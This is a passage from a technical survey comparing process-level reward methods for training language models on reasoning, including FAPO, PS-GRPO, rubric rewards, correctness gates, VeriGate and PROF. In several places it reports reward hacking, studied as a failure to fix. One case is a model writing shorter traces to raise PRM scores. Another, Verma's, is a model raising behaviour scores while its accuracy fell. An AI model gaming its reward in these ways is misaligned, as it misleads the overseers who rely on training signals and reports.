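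GRPO calculates advantages separately for each problem, so this change doesn't follow a set schedule. The same update can encourage flawed positives on a hard problem and discourage them on an easy one. Ding and colleagues describe a shift from a "warm-up" stage to a "refinement" stage, but a model goes through these stages at different times for different problems.

They chose $\lambda = 1$ because it puts the turning point where sound and wrong traces are equally common. They also tried a weaker and a stronger penalty with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

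| $\lambda$ | Reward for a flawed positive | Ratio of sound to wrong traces at the turning point | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (answer only) | 1 | none | 32.1 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 | 34.6 |
| 1 (default) | 0 | 1 | 36.8 |
| 4/3 | −1/3 | 1/2 | 39.6 |
| 2 (hard gate) | −1 | 0 | not reported |

(The paper labels the weaker and stronger settings $\lambda = 1/3$ and $\lambda = -1/3$, but these are the rewards for a flawed positive. The values of $\lambda$ above match its turning points.)

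The score rose with each increase in the penalty. This supports penalizing flawed positives, but it weakens the argument that the penalty should be mild. A hard gate might have scored even higher than the harshest setting tested.

Ding and colleagues also argue that FAPO makes training more stable. When the ratio of sound to wrong traces exceeds $4/\lambda - 1$, the penalty increases the standard deviation of the rewards, which they expect to make the advantages smaller. The standard deviation does increase, but the penalty also lowers the mean reward, which raises the advantage of sound traces. With $\lambda = 1$, the second effect is always larger. For example, in a group with six sound traces, one flawed positive and one wrong answer, the advantage of a sound trace rises from +0.38 to +0.54. FAPO's learning curves were smoother than those of answer-only training, but this argument doesn't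 explain why.

### Results from FAPO

In the larger of their two main experiments, Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on the DAPO-Math problems, with eight traces per problem. They compared FAPO with the same recipe using answer-only rewards. The table shows percent accuracy, the percentage of correct answers with flawed reasoning, and the number of flawed solutions found by hand among 20 correct answers.

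| Test | Measure | Answer only | FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Accuracy | 38.9 | 42.4 |
| | Flawed, Qwen3-32B as judge | 15.5 | 7.1 |
| | Flawed, manual check | 4 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| AIME 2025 | Accuracy | 29.5 | 33.5 |
| | Flawed, Qwen3-32B as judge | 10.9 | 1.7 |
| | Flawed, manual check | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Accuracy | 51.0 | 53.1 |
| | Flawed, Qwen3-32B as judge | 45.7 | 42.0 |
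| | Flawed, manual check | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

FAPO gave higher accuracy on all three tests. It also did better on two easier mathematics tests and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, where accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.6% even though training included only mathematics. The gain on each AIME is about one problem out of 30, so improvement on all six tests is better evidence than the gain on any one.

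The improvement looks larger if we count only correct answers with valid steps. On AIME 2024, multiplying accuracy by the share of correct answers without flawed steps gives about 33% for answer-only training and 39% for FAPO. On AIME 2025, the figures are about 26% and 33%.

GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions with four options each. Qwen3-32B still found flawed steps in 42% of the correct answers from the model trained with FAPO. A model can guess a letter far more easily than a three-digit number, and the training problems, which had whole-number answers, gave it little practice at justifying a choice between options.

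Qwen3-32B is not an independent judge of these results, because it labelled the data used to train FAPO's judge. A model trained with that judge could learn to avoid the errors that Qwen3-32B detects and still make the ones it misses. The manual check is therefore important, but very small. Across the three tests, Ding and colleagues found flaws in 15 of 60 solutions from the answer-only model and 9 of 60 from the FAPO model. The difference is in the same direction as in Qwen3-32B's results, but a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

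FAPO increased training time by less than 20%. The judge wrote about 3,200 tokens per critique for the 32B model, whose traces averaged 2,300 tokens, but it ran at the same time as other parts of the training system. The judge takes a smaller share of training time when models write longer traces. With Qwen3-4B, which wrote about 12,000 tokens per trace, the critiques were only slightly longer and the judge took 10% of the training time.

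The FAPO model's traces also became shorter than those of the answer-only model later in training. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the model solving problems directly instead of making mistakes and correcting them. Another possibility is that training discouraged visible self-correction, because their judge looks for the earliest error and is not instructed to ignore errors that the model later corrects.

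### Penalizing a sudden drop in PRM scores

A process reward model (PRM) can also trigger a graded penalty. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) introduced an early version of this penalty, PS-GRPO, for problems that combine text and images. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, URSA-8B, on about a million worked solutions, then trained a PRM of the same size to score its steps.

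The PRM's training data came from three sources. The first was about 553,000 solutions with wrong answers. To find the first error in each, the researchers sampled continuations from the middle step, then searched the second half if any continuation reached the correct answer and the first half otherwise. They repeated this until they had located the step. The second was about 180,000 solutions with correct answers, in which they labelled every step as correct. For the third, Gemini 1.5 Flash inserted a misreading of the image into each of about 302,000 correct solutions and labelled every step from that point on as wrong.

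At first the researchers added the PRM's scores directly to the reward, either as an average over the trace or as a separate score for each step. Both versions led to lower accuracy than plain GRPO, and the traces became shorter. The PRM had learned to give low scores to later steps, because its training labels counted everything after the first error as wrong. A model could therefore raise its average score by writing fewer steps. Ding and colleagues had a related failure when they rewarded the proportion of correct steps before the first error.

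However, the PRM remained good at choosing the best of several traces throughout training. The researchers concluded that they could trust a comparison between scores more than the scores themselves. PS-GRPO therefore looks for a sharp relative drop from one step to the next. If $p_j$ is the PRM's score for step $j$, the largest drop in a trace is

$$\delta = \max_j \frac{p_j - p_{j+1}}{p_j}$$

A correct answer earns 1 if $\delta$ is below a threshold $\rho$, and $1-\gamma$ otherwise. A wrong answer earns 0. The researchers chose $\rho = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, so the three rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, which is equivalent to FAPO's default.

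The earlier trace had step scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.95. Its largest drop, from 0.9 to 0.4, is 56% of the earlier score, so a correct answer receives a reward of only 0.5. A trace with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 falls just as low, but no single drop exceeds 29%, so a correct answer receives the full reward. The rule does not penalize the gradual decline in scores that the PRM tends to produce in long traces, but it can also miss an error when the PRM's scores fall over several steps.

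The researchers trained URSA-8B on about 15,000 problems, with eight traces per problem, and tested it on six benchmarks. PS-GRPO raised average accuracy from 54.7% to 58.2%. The researchers report relative improvements of 6.8% for PS-GRPO and 3.1% for plain GRPO with the same data and settings. The 3.1% figure implies that plain GRPO averaged about 56.4%. They also varied the penalty.

| Reward for a correct answer with a sharp drop | Average accuracy |
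|---|---|
| 1 (plain GRPO) | about 56.4 |
| 0.7 | 57.9 |
| 0.5 | 58.2 |
| 0.3 | 57.5 |
| 0 (hard gate) | 55.8 |

(The paper gives 56.3 for the hard gate, but the six scores it lists average 55.8.)

Here the hard gate was no better than answer-only training, and all three graded penalties beat both. The researchers attribute the hard gate's result to excessive trust in the PRM, which can leave a group with no rewards at all. The size of the penalty seems to matter less than the threshold $\rho$. Changing $\rho$ to 0.2 or 0.4 lowered the score by about a point, which is more than the difference in scores between giving a flagged answer a reward of 0.3 and giving it 0.5.

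These results differ from those of Ding and colleagues, whose scores kept rising as the penalty became harsher. The quality of the step check may explain the difference. Ding and colleagues trained their judge specifically to find errors in correct-answer traces. The PRM in PS-GRPO learned from correct-answer solutions whose labels marked every step as valid, including any flawed steps. A harsh penalty does more damage when the check often flags the wrong traces, as Wang and colleagues also found when they used weaker judges for their hard gate.

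It is also unclear how many flawed positives PS-GRPO identifies. The researchers tested the drop signal by measuring how often traces with a sharp drop had wrong answers. An answer check already catches those traces, and PS-GRPO penalizes only traces with correct answers. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* doesn't measure whether the trained model's reasoning improved, so its results support using a graded penalty to raise accuracy but don't show that the penalty makes traces sounder.

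### Marks out of ten

Mang and colleagues give each trace a mark from 0 to 10, rather than giving every flawed positive the same reduced reward. Their 4-billion-parameter Rubric Reward Model, described earlier, assigns the mark using a marking scheme specific to the problem. They then divide the mark by 10 to get a reward between 0 and 1.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics from instructions that include an example rubric for proving that four given points form a square. The example gives 1 point for stating the aim and a strategy, 6 for verifying the necessary properties and 3 for drawing the conclusion correctly. A solution that proves only that the four sides are equal can't earn full marks, because the shape could be a rhombus that isn't a square. The instructions require specific, observable actions and forbid vague terms such as "rigor".

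Mang and colleagues excluded problems that Gemini itself answered incorrectly. Gemini then marked many solutions to the remaining problems, and the smaller model learned to reproduce its marks. In the final stage of its training, the scorer received a reward of

$$1 - \frac{|s_{\text{predicted}} - s_{\text{target}}|}{10}$$

For example, if Gemini gave a solution 9 points and the scorer predicted 7, the reward was 0.8. People checked 1,320 of Gemini's marks against the rubrics and judged 12 too high and 7 too low.

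The rubric mark replaces the answer check. The scorer's input includes the problem, the rubric and the trace, but not a separate reference answer. A rubric can award points for the correct result, so the answer may affect the mark, but no rule sets the reward for a wrong answer to 0. A trace that reaches a wrong answer through a small slip at the end could receive 7 points, while a flawed positive with little valid reasoning receives 3. The Rubric Reward Model penalizes flawed positives by varying amounts, but unlike FAPO and PS-GRPO, it doesn't guarantee that they receive more reward than wrong answers.

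Mang and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 problems for 200 steps, and compared the result with a model trained the same way on answers alone. On AIME 2024, Verified Pass@1024 rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the number with at least one apparently sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 8 to about 19. Standard Pass@1024 also rose, from about 58% to 84%. The rubric-trained model did better on both measures on all four mathematics benchmarks, whatever the number of attempts.

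Verified Pass@1024 can be too high, because a single mistake by the judge can make an unsolved problem count as solved. Gemini, the judge in this evaluation, passed about 3% of the flawed solutions in the comparison with human annotators. If a model produced 50 flawed positives and no sound solutions for a problem, and Gemini's mistakes were independent, there would be a 78% chance that it passed at least one of the 50. But these mistakes probably don't explain the improvement. Gemini passed about 5% of the flawed solutions from the answer-only model and under 1% of those from the rubric-trained model, so its mistakes should have helped the answer-only model more.

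The human labels from the same comparison suggest a smaller change in typical solutions. Among the answer-only model's correct answers, annotators found 251 sound solutions and 152 flawed ones, compared with 304 sound and 153 flawed for the rubric-trained model. The flawed share fell only from 38% to 33%, a difference that could be due to chance. The rubric-trained model seems to have produced more sound solutions but about the same number of flawed ones.

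The kinds of error changed more. Mang and colleagues report that miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 cases to 50. Neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113 and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which they attribute to longer, more detailed solutions that leave more room for mistakes.

These counts leave out every solution that Gemini gave full marks under the rubric because, Mang and colleagues explain, a rubric reward can't correct errors the rubric misses. But training with rubric rewards should make full marks more common, so the exclusion may hide more of the remaining errors in the rubric-trained model than in the answer-only model. The 71% fall therefore applies to miracle steps that the rubrics could detect, and the fall in all miracle steps may be smaller.

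Both training and evaluation used Gemini, but with different instructions. For the final evaluation, Gemini received the correct answer and a list of the six error types instead of a rubric, and checked whether each solution contained an error. It agreed with human annotators on 88.4% of solutions from the rubric-trained model and 87.9% of those from the answer-only model, so there is no sign of bias towards either model. This makes the evaluation more convincing than FAPO's, which relies on a much smaller manual check.

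A single mark for the whole trace still doesn't show which steps are good and which are bad. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* analysed 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B and found that 350 of the 1,928 steps in correct-answer traces (18.2%) were wrong. The paper's method rewards each step separately, based on the rubric. It outperformed the other reinforcement learning methods in the paper on six reasoning benchmarks, and the models trained with it got stuck in self-correction loops less often.

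## Credit for good steps only after a correct answer

The rubric marks that Mang and colleagues used as rewards can give a wrong answer more than a correct one. A correctness gate rules this out by giving credit for good steps only if the final answer is correct:

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{answer correct}] \times \bigl(b + (1-b)\,q\bigr)$$

Here $b$ is a base reward for a correct answer and $q$ is a step score between 0 and 1. If $q$ is 1 when every step is valid and 0 otherwise, a sound solution earns 1, a flawed positive earns $b$ and a wrong answer earns 0. A graded penalty with $c = b$ gives the same rewards, so training is the same whether the difference is called a bonus or a penalty. FAPO's default, for example, is equivalent to a base reward of 0.5 and a bonus of 0.5.

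In practice, the two approaches differ in the step score $q$. With a correctness gate, $q$ is often continuous and may measure something other than validity. *ReCode* (2025), a method for training models to write programs, adds a score for reasoning quality only if the program works. *HaPRL* (2026) trains models that search for information about images, and its score measures how well they gather evidence.

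A continuous score also changes where GRPO finds a training signal. Suppose a share $p$ of a group's traces have correct answers, and the rewards of those traces have mean $\mu$ and variance $\nu$. As *SCOPE-RL* shows, the variance of the whole group's rewards is

$$\sigma^2 = p\,\nu + p\,(1-p)\,\mu^2$$

If every answer is wrong, this is zero and the group provides no signal, as under a hard gate. If every answer is correct, only $\nu$ remains, so the step score determines all the advantages. GRPO then magnifies small differences. If four of eight correct traces earn 0.92 and the other four earn 0.90, their advantages are +1 and −1, a gap as large as the one between right and wrong answers in the group of eight under answer-only training. A judge's arbitrary preferences can strongly influence such groups.

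### Why wrong answers earn nothing

If credit for good steps doesn't depend on a correct answer, a model can collect that credit while answering worse. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports this in a 4-billion-parameter model that answered questions by searching for documents. Its reward was a weighted sum of answer correctness and several measures of good behaviour, such as citing evidence and avoiding redundant searches. Between training steps 500 and 1,000, the training reward rose to about 0.50, but the share of new questions answered exactly right fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training later collapsed, and doubling the maximum response length didn't prevent a second collapse.

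Verma replaced the sum with a smooth correctness gate:

$$r = f + f\,\sigma(f)\,B$$

Here $f$ measures from 0 to 1 how closely the answer matches the reference, $B$ combines the behaviour scores, and $\sigma(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$. The factor in front of $B$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-matching one and 0.73 for a perfect one. Verma reports that this stopped the model from raising its behaviour scores at the expense of accuracy. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because two evaluations of the best checkpoint, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%.

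Tu, Li and Wen (2026) tested the gate on mathematics in *H2R*. They collected 151 problems that each define an unfamiliar concept and include three questions about it, with later questions building on earlier ones. One problem defines sequences of points on an 8 × 8 grid in which each move changes one coordinate by 3 and the other by 4. The first question is to find the second point of a sequence that starts at (3, 3), and the last is to prove that no sequence can contain all 64 points.

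The model had to answer only the third question. During training, its prompt also contained hints, which were worked solutions to the first two. In the practical version of the method, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the hints. In the "oracle" version, people wrote them, which shows what the method could achieve if the hints were always right. The model received no hints at test time.

The reward doesn't depend on whether a trace uses the hints. Instead, o3-mini decides whether the answer is correct and gives the reasoning a mark $p$ from 1 to 5. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns

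$$r = 0.6 + 0.4 \times \min(1,\ p/4)$$

The lowest mark is 1, so a correct answer always earns at least 0.7. Tu and colleagues compared this reward with two versions that also give wrong answers some credit for their reasoning. All three used oracle hints and the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Test problems solved, of 46 | Wrong answers with a mark of 3 or more (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
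| Full correctness gate | 45.65 | 21 | 0.0 |
| Softened gate | 41.30 | 19 | 18.7 |
| No gate | 39.13 | 18 | 34.2 |

In the last column, about a third of the ungated model's wrong answers had reasoning that the judge rated as decent, which is why a gate might be needed. The 0.0% is harder to interpret because a gate changes the reward, not the judge's mark. It may only mean that such answers earned no reward.

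The accuracy differences amount to two or three problems, and another result in the paper suggests that chance could explain much of them. Tu and colleagues sampled only two traces per problem, so GRPO gives the higher-reward trace an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however large the gap between their rewards. Changing the base reward from 0.6 to 0.5 or 0.7 never changes which trace has the higher reward, so it should have no effect on training. Yet accuracy was 42.75% with a base reward of 0.5, 45.65% with 0.6 and 42.03% with 0.7. This 3.6-point spread is almost as large as the 4.35-point difference between the full and softened gates.

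Even without the gate, a wrong answer could earn at most 0.4 (assuming the weights stayed the same), so it always scored below a correct one. The two rewards therefore gave different advantages only when both traces were wrong, and the comparison tested the effect of that difference. From such a pair, the ungated model learned to prefer the wrong answer with the higher-scoring steps, while the gated model learned nothing.

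Most of the gain from H2R seems to come from the hints. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 19.57% of the test problems after ordinary GRPO without hints and 34.78% after training with o3-mini's hints. When the researchers kept the gated reward but took the hints from unrelated problems, the model solved 21.74%, one more problem than after ordinary GRPO.

H2R also provides little evidence about flawed positives. The third question usually asks for a proof, so o3-mini has to judge the reasoning before it can call the answer correct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average reasoning mark rose from 2.81 without hints to 3.89 with oracle hints. But wrong answers can't receive more than 3, so higher accuracy alone would tend to raise the average.

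### Rewarding useful steps

*SCOPE-RL* uses a correctness gate in the second of two training stages. The first stage helps the model reach correct answers on hard problems. If fewer than half of the model's eight attempts at a problem succeed, it receives the problem again with a chain of sub-questions and earns partial credit for answering them correctly in order.

In the second stage, the model works on the original problems. A wrong answer earns 0. For a correct answer, GPT-4.1-mini divides the trace into steps and gives each one of five labels: useful, mechanical (correct but routine), redundant, reversion (needlessly doubting a correct step) or error. The reward is a product:

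$$r = u \times \prod_k (1-\lambda_k r_k) \times \frac{1}{1+0.5\ln(N+1)}$$

Here $u$ is the share of useful steps, $N$ is the number of steps and $r_k$ is the share of steps with each of the other four labels. The weights $\lambda_k$ are 0.05 for mechanical steps, 0.20 for redundant steps, 0.25 for reversions and 0.40 for errors. The last factor favours short traces. There is no base reward, so a correct answer without any useful steps receives no reward.

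This formula measures the useful share of a trace more than its validity, as three ten-step traces illustrate.

| Steps | All valid? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 9 useful, 1 mechanical | yes | 0.41 |
| 9 useful, 1 error | no | 0.39 |
| 7 useful, 3 mechanical | yes | 0.31 |

Replacing a routine calculation with an error lowers the reward by only 0.02. The flawed trace also gets a higher reward than the sound trace that shows more of its arithmetic, so training could favour invalid solutions.

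The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 2,400 problems each from DAPO-Math and Big-Math, and compared the results with those of answer-only GRPO given the same total amount of training. Accuracy is averaged over four math and science tests. The position of the first error is measured only in traces that contain an error, and 0.6 means the error occurs 60% of the way through.

| Problems | Training | Accuracy (%) | Useful steps (%) | First error | Tokens |
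|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Math | Answer only | 55.80 | 56.79 | 0.606 | 6,936 |
| | First stage | 65.86 | 60.73 | 0.638 | 6,948 |
| | Both stages | 66.35 | 64.52 | 0.703 | 5,815 |
| Big-Math | Answer only | 53.58 | 59.73 | 0.656 | 8,228 |
| | First stage | 62.36 | 61.92 | 0.666 | 6,245 |
| | Both stages | 64.79 | 66.47 | 0.738 | 5,994 |

The full method gained more than 10 points over answer-only training, but the stage with the correctness gate contributed only 0.5 and 2.4 of them. Even this small gain depended on the exact reward. When the researchers trained the same first-stage model with five alternative second-stage rewards, average accuracy fell from 65.86% to between 58.8% and 64.0%. One alternative, which kept the gate and the judge but gave each trace a single overall score, reached 63.98%. Withholding credit from wrong answers therefore doesn't guarantee that rewarding the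 steps of correct answers will preserve accuracy.

The second stage also seems to have narrowed the range of problems the model could solve with many attempts. The first-stage model solved 14 of the 15 problems in the first half of AIME 2025 within 128 attempts, while the final model solved 12.

The effect on traces was clearer. The share of useful steps, as judged with Gemini 3 Flash rather than the training judge, rose by about 4 points in the second stage for both collections. Three experts also compared 200 pairs of correct solutions from the answer-only model and the final model. By majority vote, they preferred the final model's solution in 72% of pairs for conciseness and 59.5% for logical coherence. This comparison measures the combined effect of both stages. None of these results shows how often correct answers contain an invalid step, and the researchers checked the judge against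 human experts only on separating useful steps from all others. The evidence that traces became shorter and better organized is therefore stronger than the evidence that they became sounder.

### Matching a reference solution

A step score can also come from comparing a trace with a known solution. Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, do this for problems with images, using simple rules instead of a judge. The model must give a result for each step, and a program checks these results in order against the validated results of one reference solution. Each reference result can be matched only once. The reward is

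$$r = 0.10F + 0.25C + 0.75\,C\,m\,(1+0.15K)$$

where $m$ is the share of the trace's steps that match. The other three terms are 1 or 0: $F$ for the correct format, $C$ for a correct final answer and $K$ for a final answer that agrees with the last step. A well-formatted wrong answer earns 0.10. A correct answer earns at least 0.35 in the same format, and up to 1.21 if all its steps match.

Because the program doesn't check the reasoning between results, it can score an invalid trace above a valid one. Suppose the reference solution reduces 16/64 by dividing top and bottom by 16, with 1/4 as its only result. A trace that wrongly cancels the sixes in one step has the same single result, so it gets the full 1.21. A trace that correctly halves top and bottom four times matches on only one of its four steps and gets about 0.57. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a valid alternative derivation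 can lose credit, and they describe the score as agreement with a reference, not proof of validity.

StructReward raised Qwen3-VL's average accuracy on four tests from 50.8% to 54.4% at 2 billion parameters, from 60.3% to 64.4% at 4 billion and from 66.2% to 70.6% at 8 billion. The baselines were the original models without any further training, while StructReward added fine-tuning on 5,000 worked solutions, reinforcement learning, and exercises in which the model judged solutions and located errors. Li and colleagues tested the effect of removing some of these exercises, but they didn't compare their reward with an answer-only reward or measure the quality of the traces, so their results don't show whether the step score contributed anything.

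### When correct answers are rare

A correctness gate can't teach a model which steps are good if the model almost never reaches a correct answer. Drawing on experience, Verma describes the gate as a fix for reward hacking, not for a model that starts with no successes. The suggested remedies are to fine-tune on worked examples first, give partial credit for answers, or start with easier problems.

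The step score affects the advantages only when at least two traces in a group are correct. A lone correct trace in a group of eight has an advantage of about +2.65, whatever the size of its reward, so a lucky guess with a poor step score is reinforced as strongly as a sound solution would be. The table shows how often groups of eight contain at least two correct traces.

| Chance that one trace is correct | No correct trace | Exactly one | Two or more |
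|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 7% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 66% | 28% | 6% |
| 20% | 17% | 34% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 3% | 96% |

For a model that succeeds 5% of the time, the step score has no effect on 94% of groups, so *SCOPE-RL* raises the success rate before it applies its gate. Mixing the two kinds of reward from the start gave an average accuracy of 60.98%, compared with 66.35% when the stages ran in order.

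### Using step scores only when every answer is wrong

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) addresses groups without any correct answers, which are common. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had no correct answer among its sampled attempts for 45.6% of the problems in the MATH collection and 82.9% of those in DAPO-Math.

The name is short for "verifier-gated", where the verifier is the answer check. It suggests that steps earn credit only after the verifier accepts the answer, but the rule works the other way:

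- If a group contains both correct and wrong answers, training uses ordinary answer-only GRPO.
- If every answer is wrong, a PRM scores the steps, and these scores determine the advantages.
- If every answer is correct, the group provides no signal.

VeriGate therefore never checks the steps behind a correct answer, so it treats flawed positives exactly as answer-only training does. It is meant to help the model learn from hard problems.

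In an all-wrong group, each step's credit is the sum of the PRM scores from that step to the end of the trace, so an early step gains credit if good steps follow it. If a trace has step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the credits are 1.9, 1.0 and 0.2. Agrawal and colleagues then subtract the mean of all the credits in the group and divide by the standard deviation, so steps in the same trace can have different advantages.

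The sum also favours long traces. Ten mediocre steps scoring 0.5 each give the first step a credit of 5, while three excellent steps scoring 0.95 each give it only 2.85. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every credit in a group doesn't change the advantages, and they present this as protection against reward hacking. But the proof doesn't cover a writing habit that raises every step score by 0.1, because the credits of earlier steps add up more scores and so rise by more.

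They trained two models on MATH and tested them on six sets of problems. Average accuracy was 24.8% with answer-only GRPO and 27.8% with VeriGate for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 42.0% and 43.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of the relative improvements on each set, so the larger model's solving three AIME problems instead of two counts as a 50% improvement.

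The gate itself made a large difference for the smaller model.

| Reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer-only GRPO | 24.8 |
| Product of PRM scores on every problem | 10.0 |
| Product of PRM scores only when every answer is wrong | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step credits on every problem | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

Replacing the answer check with PRM scores cut accuracy by more than half. Using the same scores only in groups where every answer was wrong raised accuracy slightly above the answer-only result. Most of the benefit came from restricting the PRM, and the more elaborate step credits added about a point.

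A second PRM, which wasn't used to train either model, also scored VeriGate's traces higher than those of the model trained on PRM products (0.142 compared with 0.033). This suggests less exploitation of the training PRM. The comparison provides little evidence about flawed positives, since fewer than 2% of the answers were correct and it didn't include an answer-only model.

Tu and colleagues found that learning from pairs of wrong answers lowered accuracy, whereas VeriGate improved accuracy by learning from groups of them. These results may not conflict, because the experiments used different judges, problems and ways of assigning credit to individual steps, and the H2R difference was only three problems. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, adding PRM scores to the advantages of all traces but centring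 the scores of the wrong ones. A wrong trace can then earn more credit than other wrong traces if its steps are better, but wrong traces as a group get no extra credit for fluent reasoning.

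## Choosing which traces to learn from during reinforcement learning

A step score can influence training without being part of the reward. With a step filter, the model generates more traces than it needs and the step check determines which ones it trains on, but the reward still depends only on the answer. Ye and colleagues built such a filter, PROF (process consistency filter), to use scores from a process reward model (PRM) without training the language model to maximize them.

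### How PROF selects traces

For each problem, the model samples $n$ traces and trains on $m$ of them. In the main experiments $n$ is 8 and $m$ is 4. PROF separates the traces with correct answers from those with wrong answers, and keeps numbers from the two parts that are as equal as possible. A PRM then scores every step, with each new line counting as a step. A trace with $H$ steps and step scores $p_1, \dots, p_H$ gets the score

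$$S = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} p_h \;-\; 10 \times \mathbf{1}[H = 1 \text{ or } H \ge 30]$$

PROF deducts 10 from the score of a correct trace that has only one step or at least 30, which puts it at the bottom of the ranking. It then keeps the correct traces with the highest scores and the wrong traces with the lowest scores. Another version keeps a random selection of the wrong traces instead. Dropping wrong traces with high scores means that training discourages fewer good steps.

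The idea of keeping a balanced subset comes from Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*. They proved that when rewards have only two values, keeping equal numbers of each maximizes the variance among the kept rewards. Their method does not check the steps. Training on only a subset saves time because computers can generate many traces in parallel, while training on them takes much more memory. With this method, GRPO reached its peak accuracy at least 1.7 times faster.

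Here is PROF applied to the group of eight, with made-up PRM scores that rank the correct traces perfectly.

| Traces | Mean PRM score | Answer-only advantage | Advantage with PROF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sound | 0.9 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 flawed positives | 0.8 | +1 | dropped |
| 2 wrong | 0.7 | −1 | dropped |
| 2 wrong | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |

PROF drops both flawed positives because two other correct traces have higher scores. A threshold of 0.5 would have kept them, since their mean score is 0.8. Dropping them doesn't discourage the model from producing such traces, whereas a hard gate would give each an advantage of −0.58.

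How much PROF filters depends on how many of the eight answers are correct.

| Correct traces among 8 | Correct traces kept | Wrong traces kept | Correct traces dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

If a problem has only one or two correct traces, PROF keeps them however bad their steps are. A single lucky guess therefore stays in the training set with three wrong traces, and if GRPO computes advantages over the kept traces, as Xu and colleagues do, the guess gets an advantage of +1.73. PROF can drop correct traces only from groups with at least three, and a model that solves a problem 20% of the time produces that many in only about 20% of groups. Ding and colleagues found that correct traces with flawed steps are most common on problems that a model seldom solves, so PROF filters least where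 these traces are most common. Like answer-only training, PROF also gives the model nothing to learn from when every answer in a group is correct.

### What the filter removes

Ye and colleagues tested the ranking on 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Claude had found flaws in 26.28% of the traces with correct answers. Dropping the lower-scoring half of these correct traces removed 65.88% of the flawed ones. For 1,000 correct traces, the numbers would be as follows:

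| | Flawed | Sound | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 263 | 737 | 26% |
| 500 kept | 90 | 410 | 18% |
| 500 dropped | 173 | 327 | 35% |

About 18% of the kept traces are still flawed, and about 65% of the dropped ones were sound. Filtering with the PRM removed 66% of the flawed traces, whereas dropping half of the traces at random would have removed 50%.

PROF does less harm by dropping sound traces than a hard gate would by failing them. If a gate failed the same 500 traces, training would treat the 327 sound ones like wrong answers. PROF leaves them out of training, so it wastes only the compute used to generate them.

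The PRM may be better at finding real errors than these figures suggest. Claude was told to count skipped intermediate steps as a flaw, so some of the 263 traces may have been brief rather than wrong. If Claude also labelled some sound traces as flawed, each one the PRM correctly kept was counted as a miss.

### Effects on accuracy

Ye and colleagues trained three models on problems from NuminaMath, which has about 860,000 problems ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions. They used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to score the steps. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five mathematics tests, with 16 attempts per problem. For the last column, they added the PRM scores to the reward instead of using them as a filter.

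| Base model | Answer-only GRPO | PROF | PRM scores in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 39.6 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 51.7 | 47.3 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.6 | 23.9 | 15.7 |

PROF's gain was only 0.3 points with LLaMA, possibly because the PRM had learned from the output of Qwen models and judged LLaMA's less reliably. Filtering only the correct traces worked better, at 25.4%, while filtering only the wrong ones lowered accuracy to 22.7%, below GRPO. Ye and colleagues therefore recommend restricting the filter to correct traces when the PRM is less reliable. (The revised version of their paper gives 22.7% as the result of filtering both parts, so one of the two versions probably has a mislabelled row.)

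PROF did worse than GRPO on AIME 2024 with the larger Qwen model. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) left that benchmark out of its comparison of training methods because the results were too noisy.

The comparison in the table favours PROF in one respect, because PROF sampled eight traces per problem and GRPO sampled four. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time, 41% of groups of four contain no correct answer, compared with 17% of groups of eight. PROF therefore gets a training signal more often, even before any step checking.

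Ye and colleagues report that PROF was still ahead by almost 2% when they compared the methods with equal numbers of sampled traces and with equal compute. They count training on a trace as taking three times as much compute as generating one. GRPO therefore uses 4 + 3 × 4 = 16 units per problem with four traces and 8 + 3 × 8 = 32 with eight. PROF samples eight traces and trains on four, which takes 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 units plus the compute for running the PRM. It uses less compute than GRPO with eight traces if scoring the traces takes fewer than 12 units.

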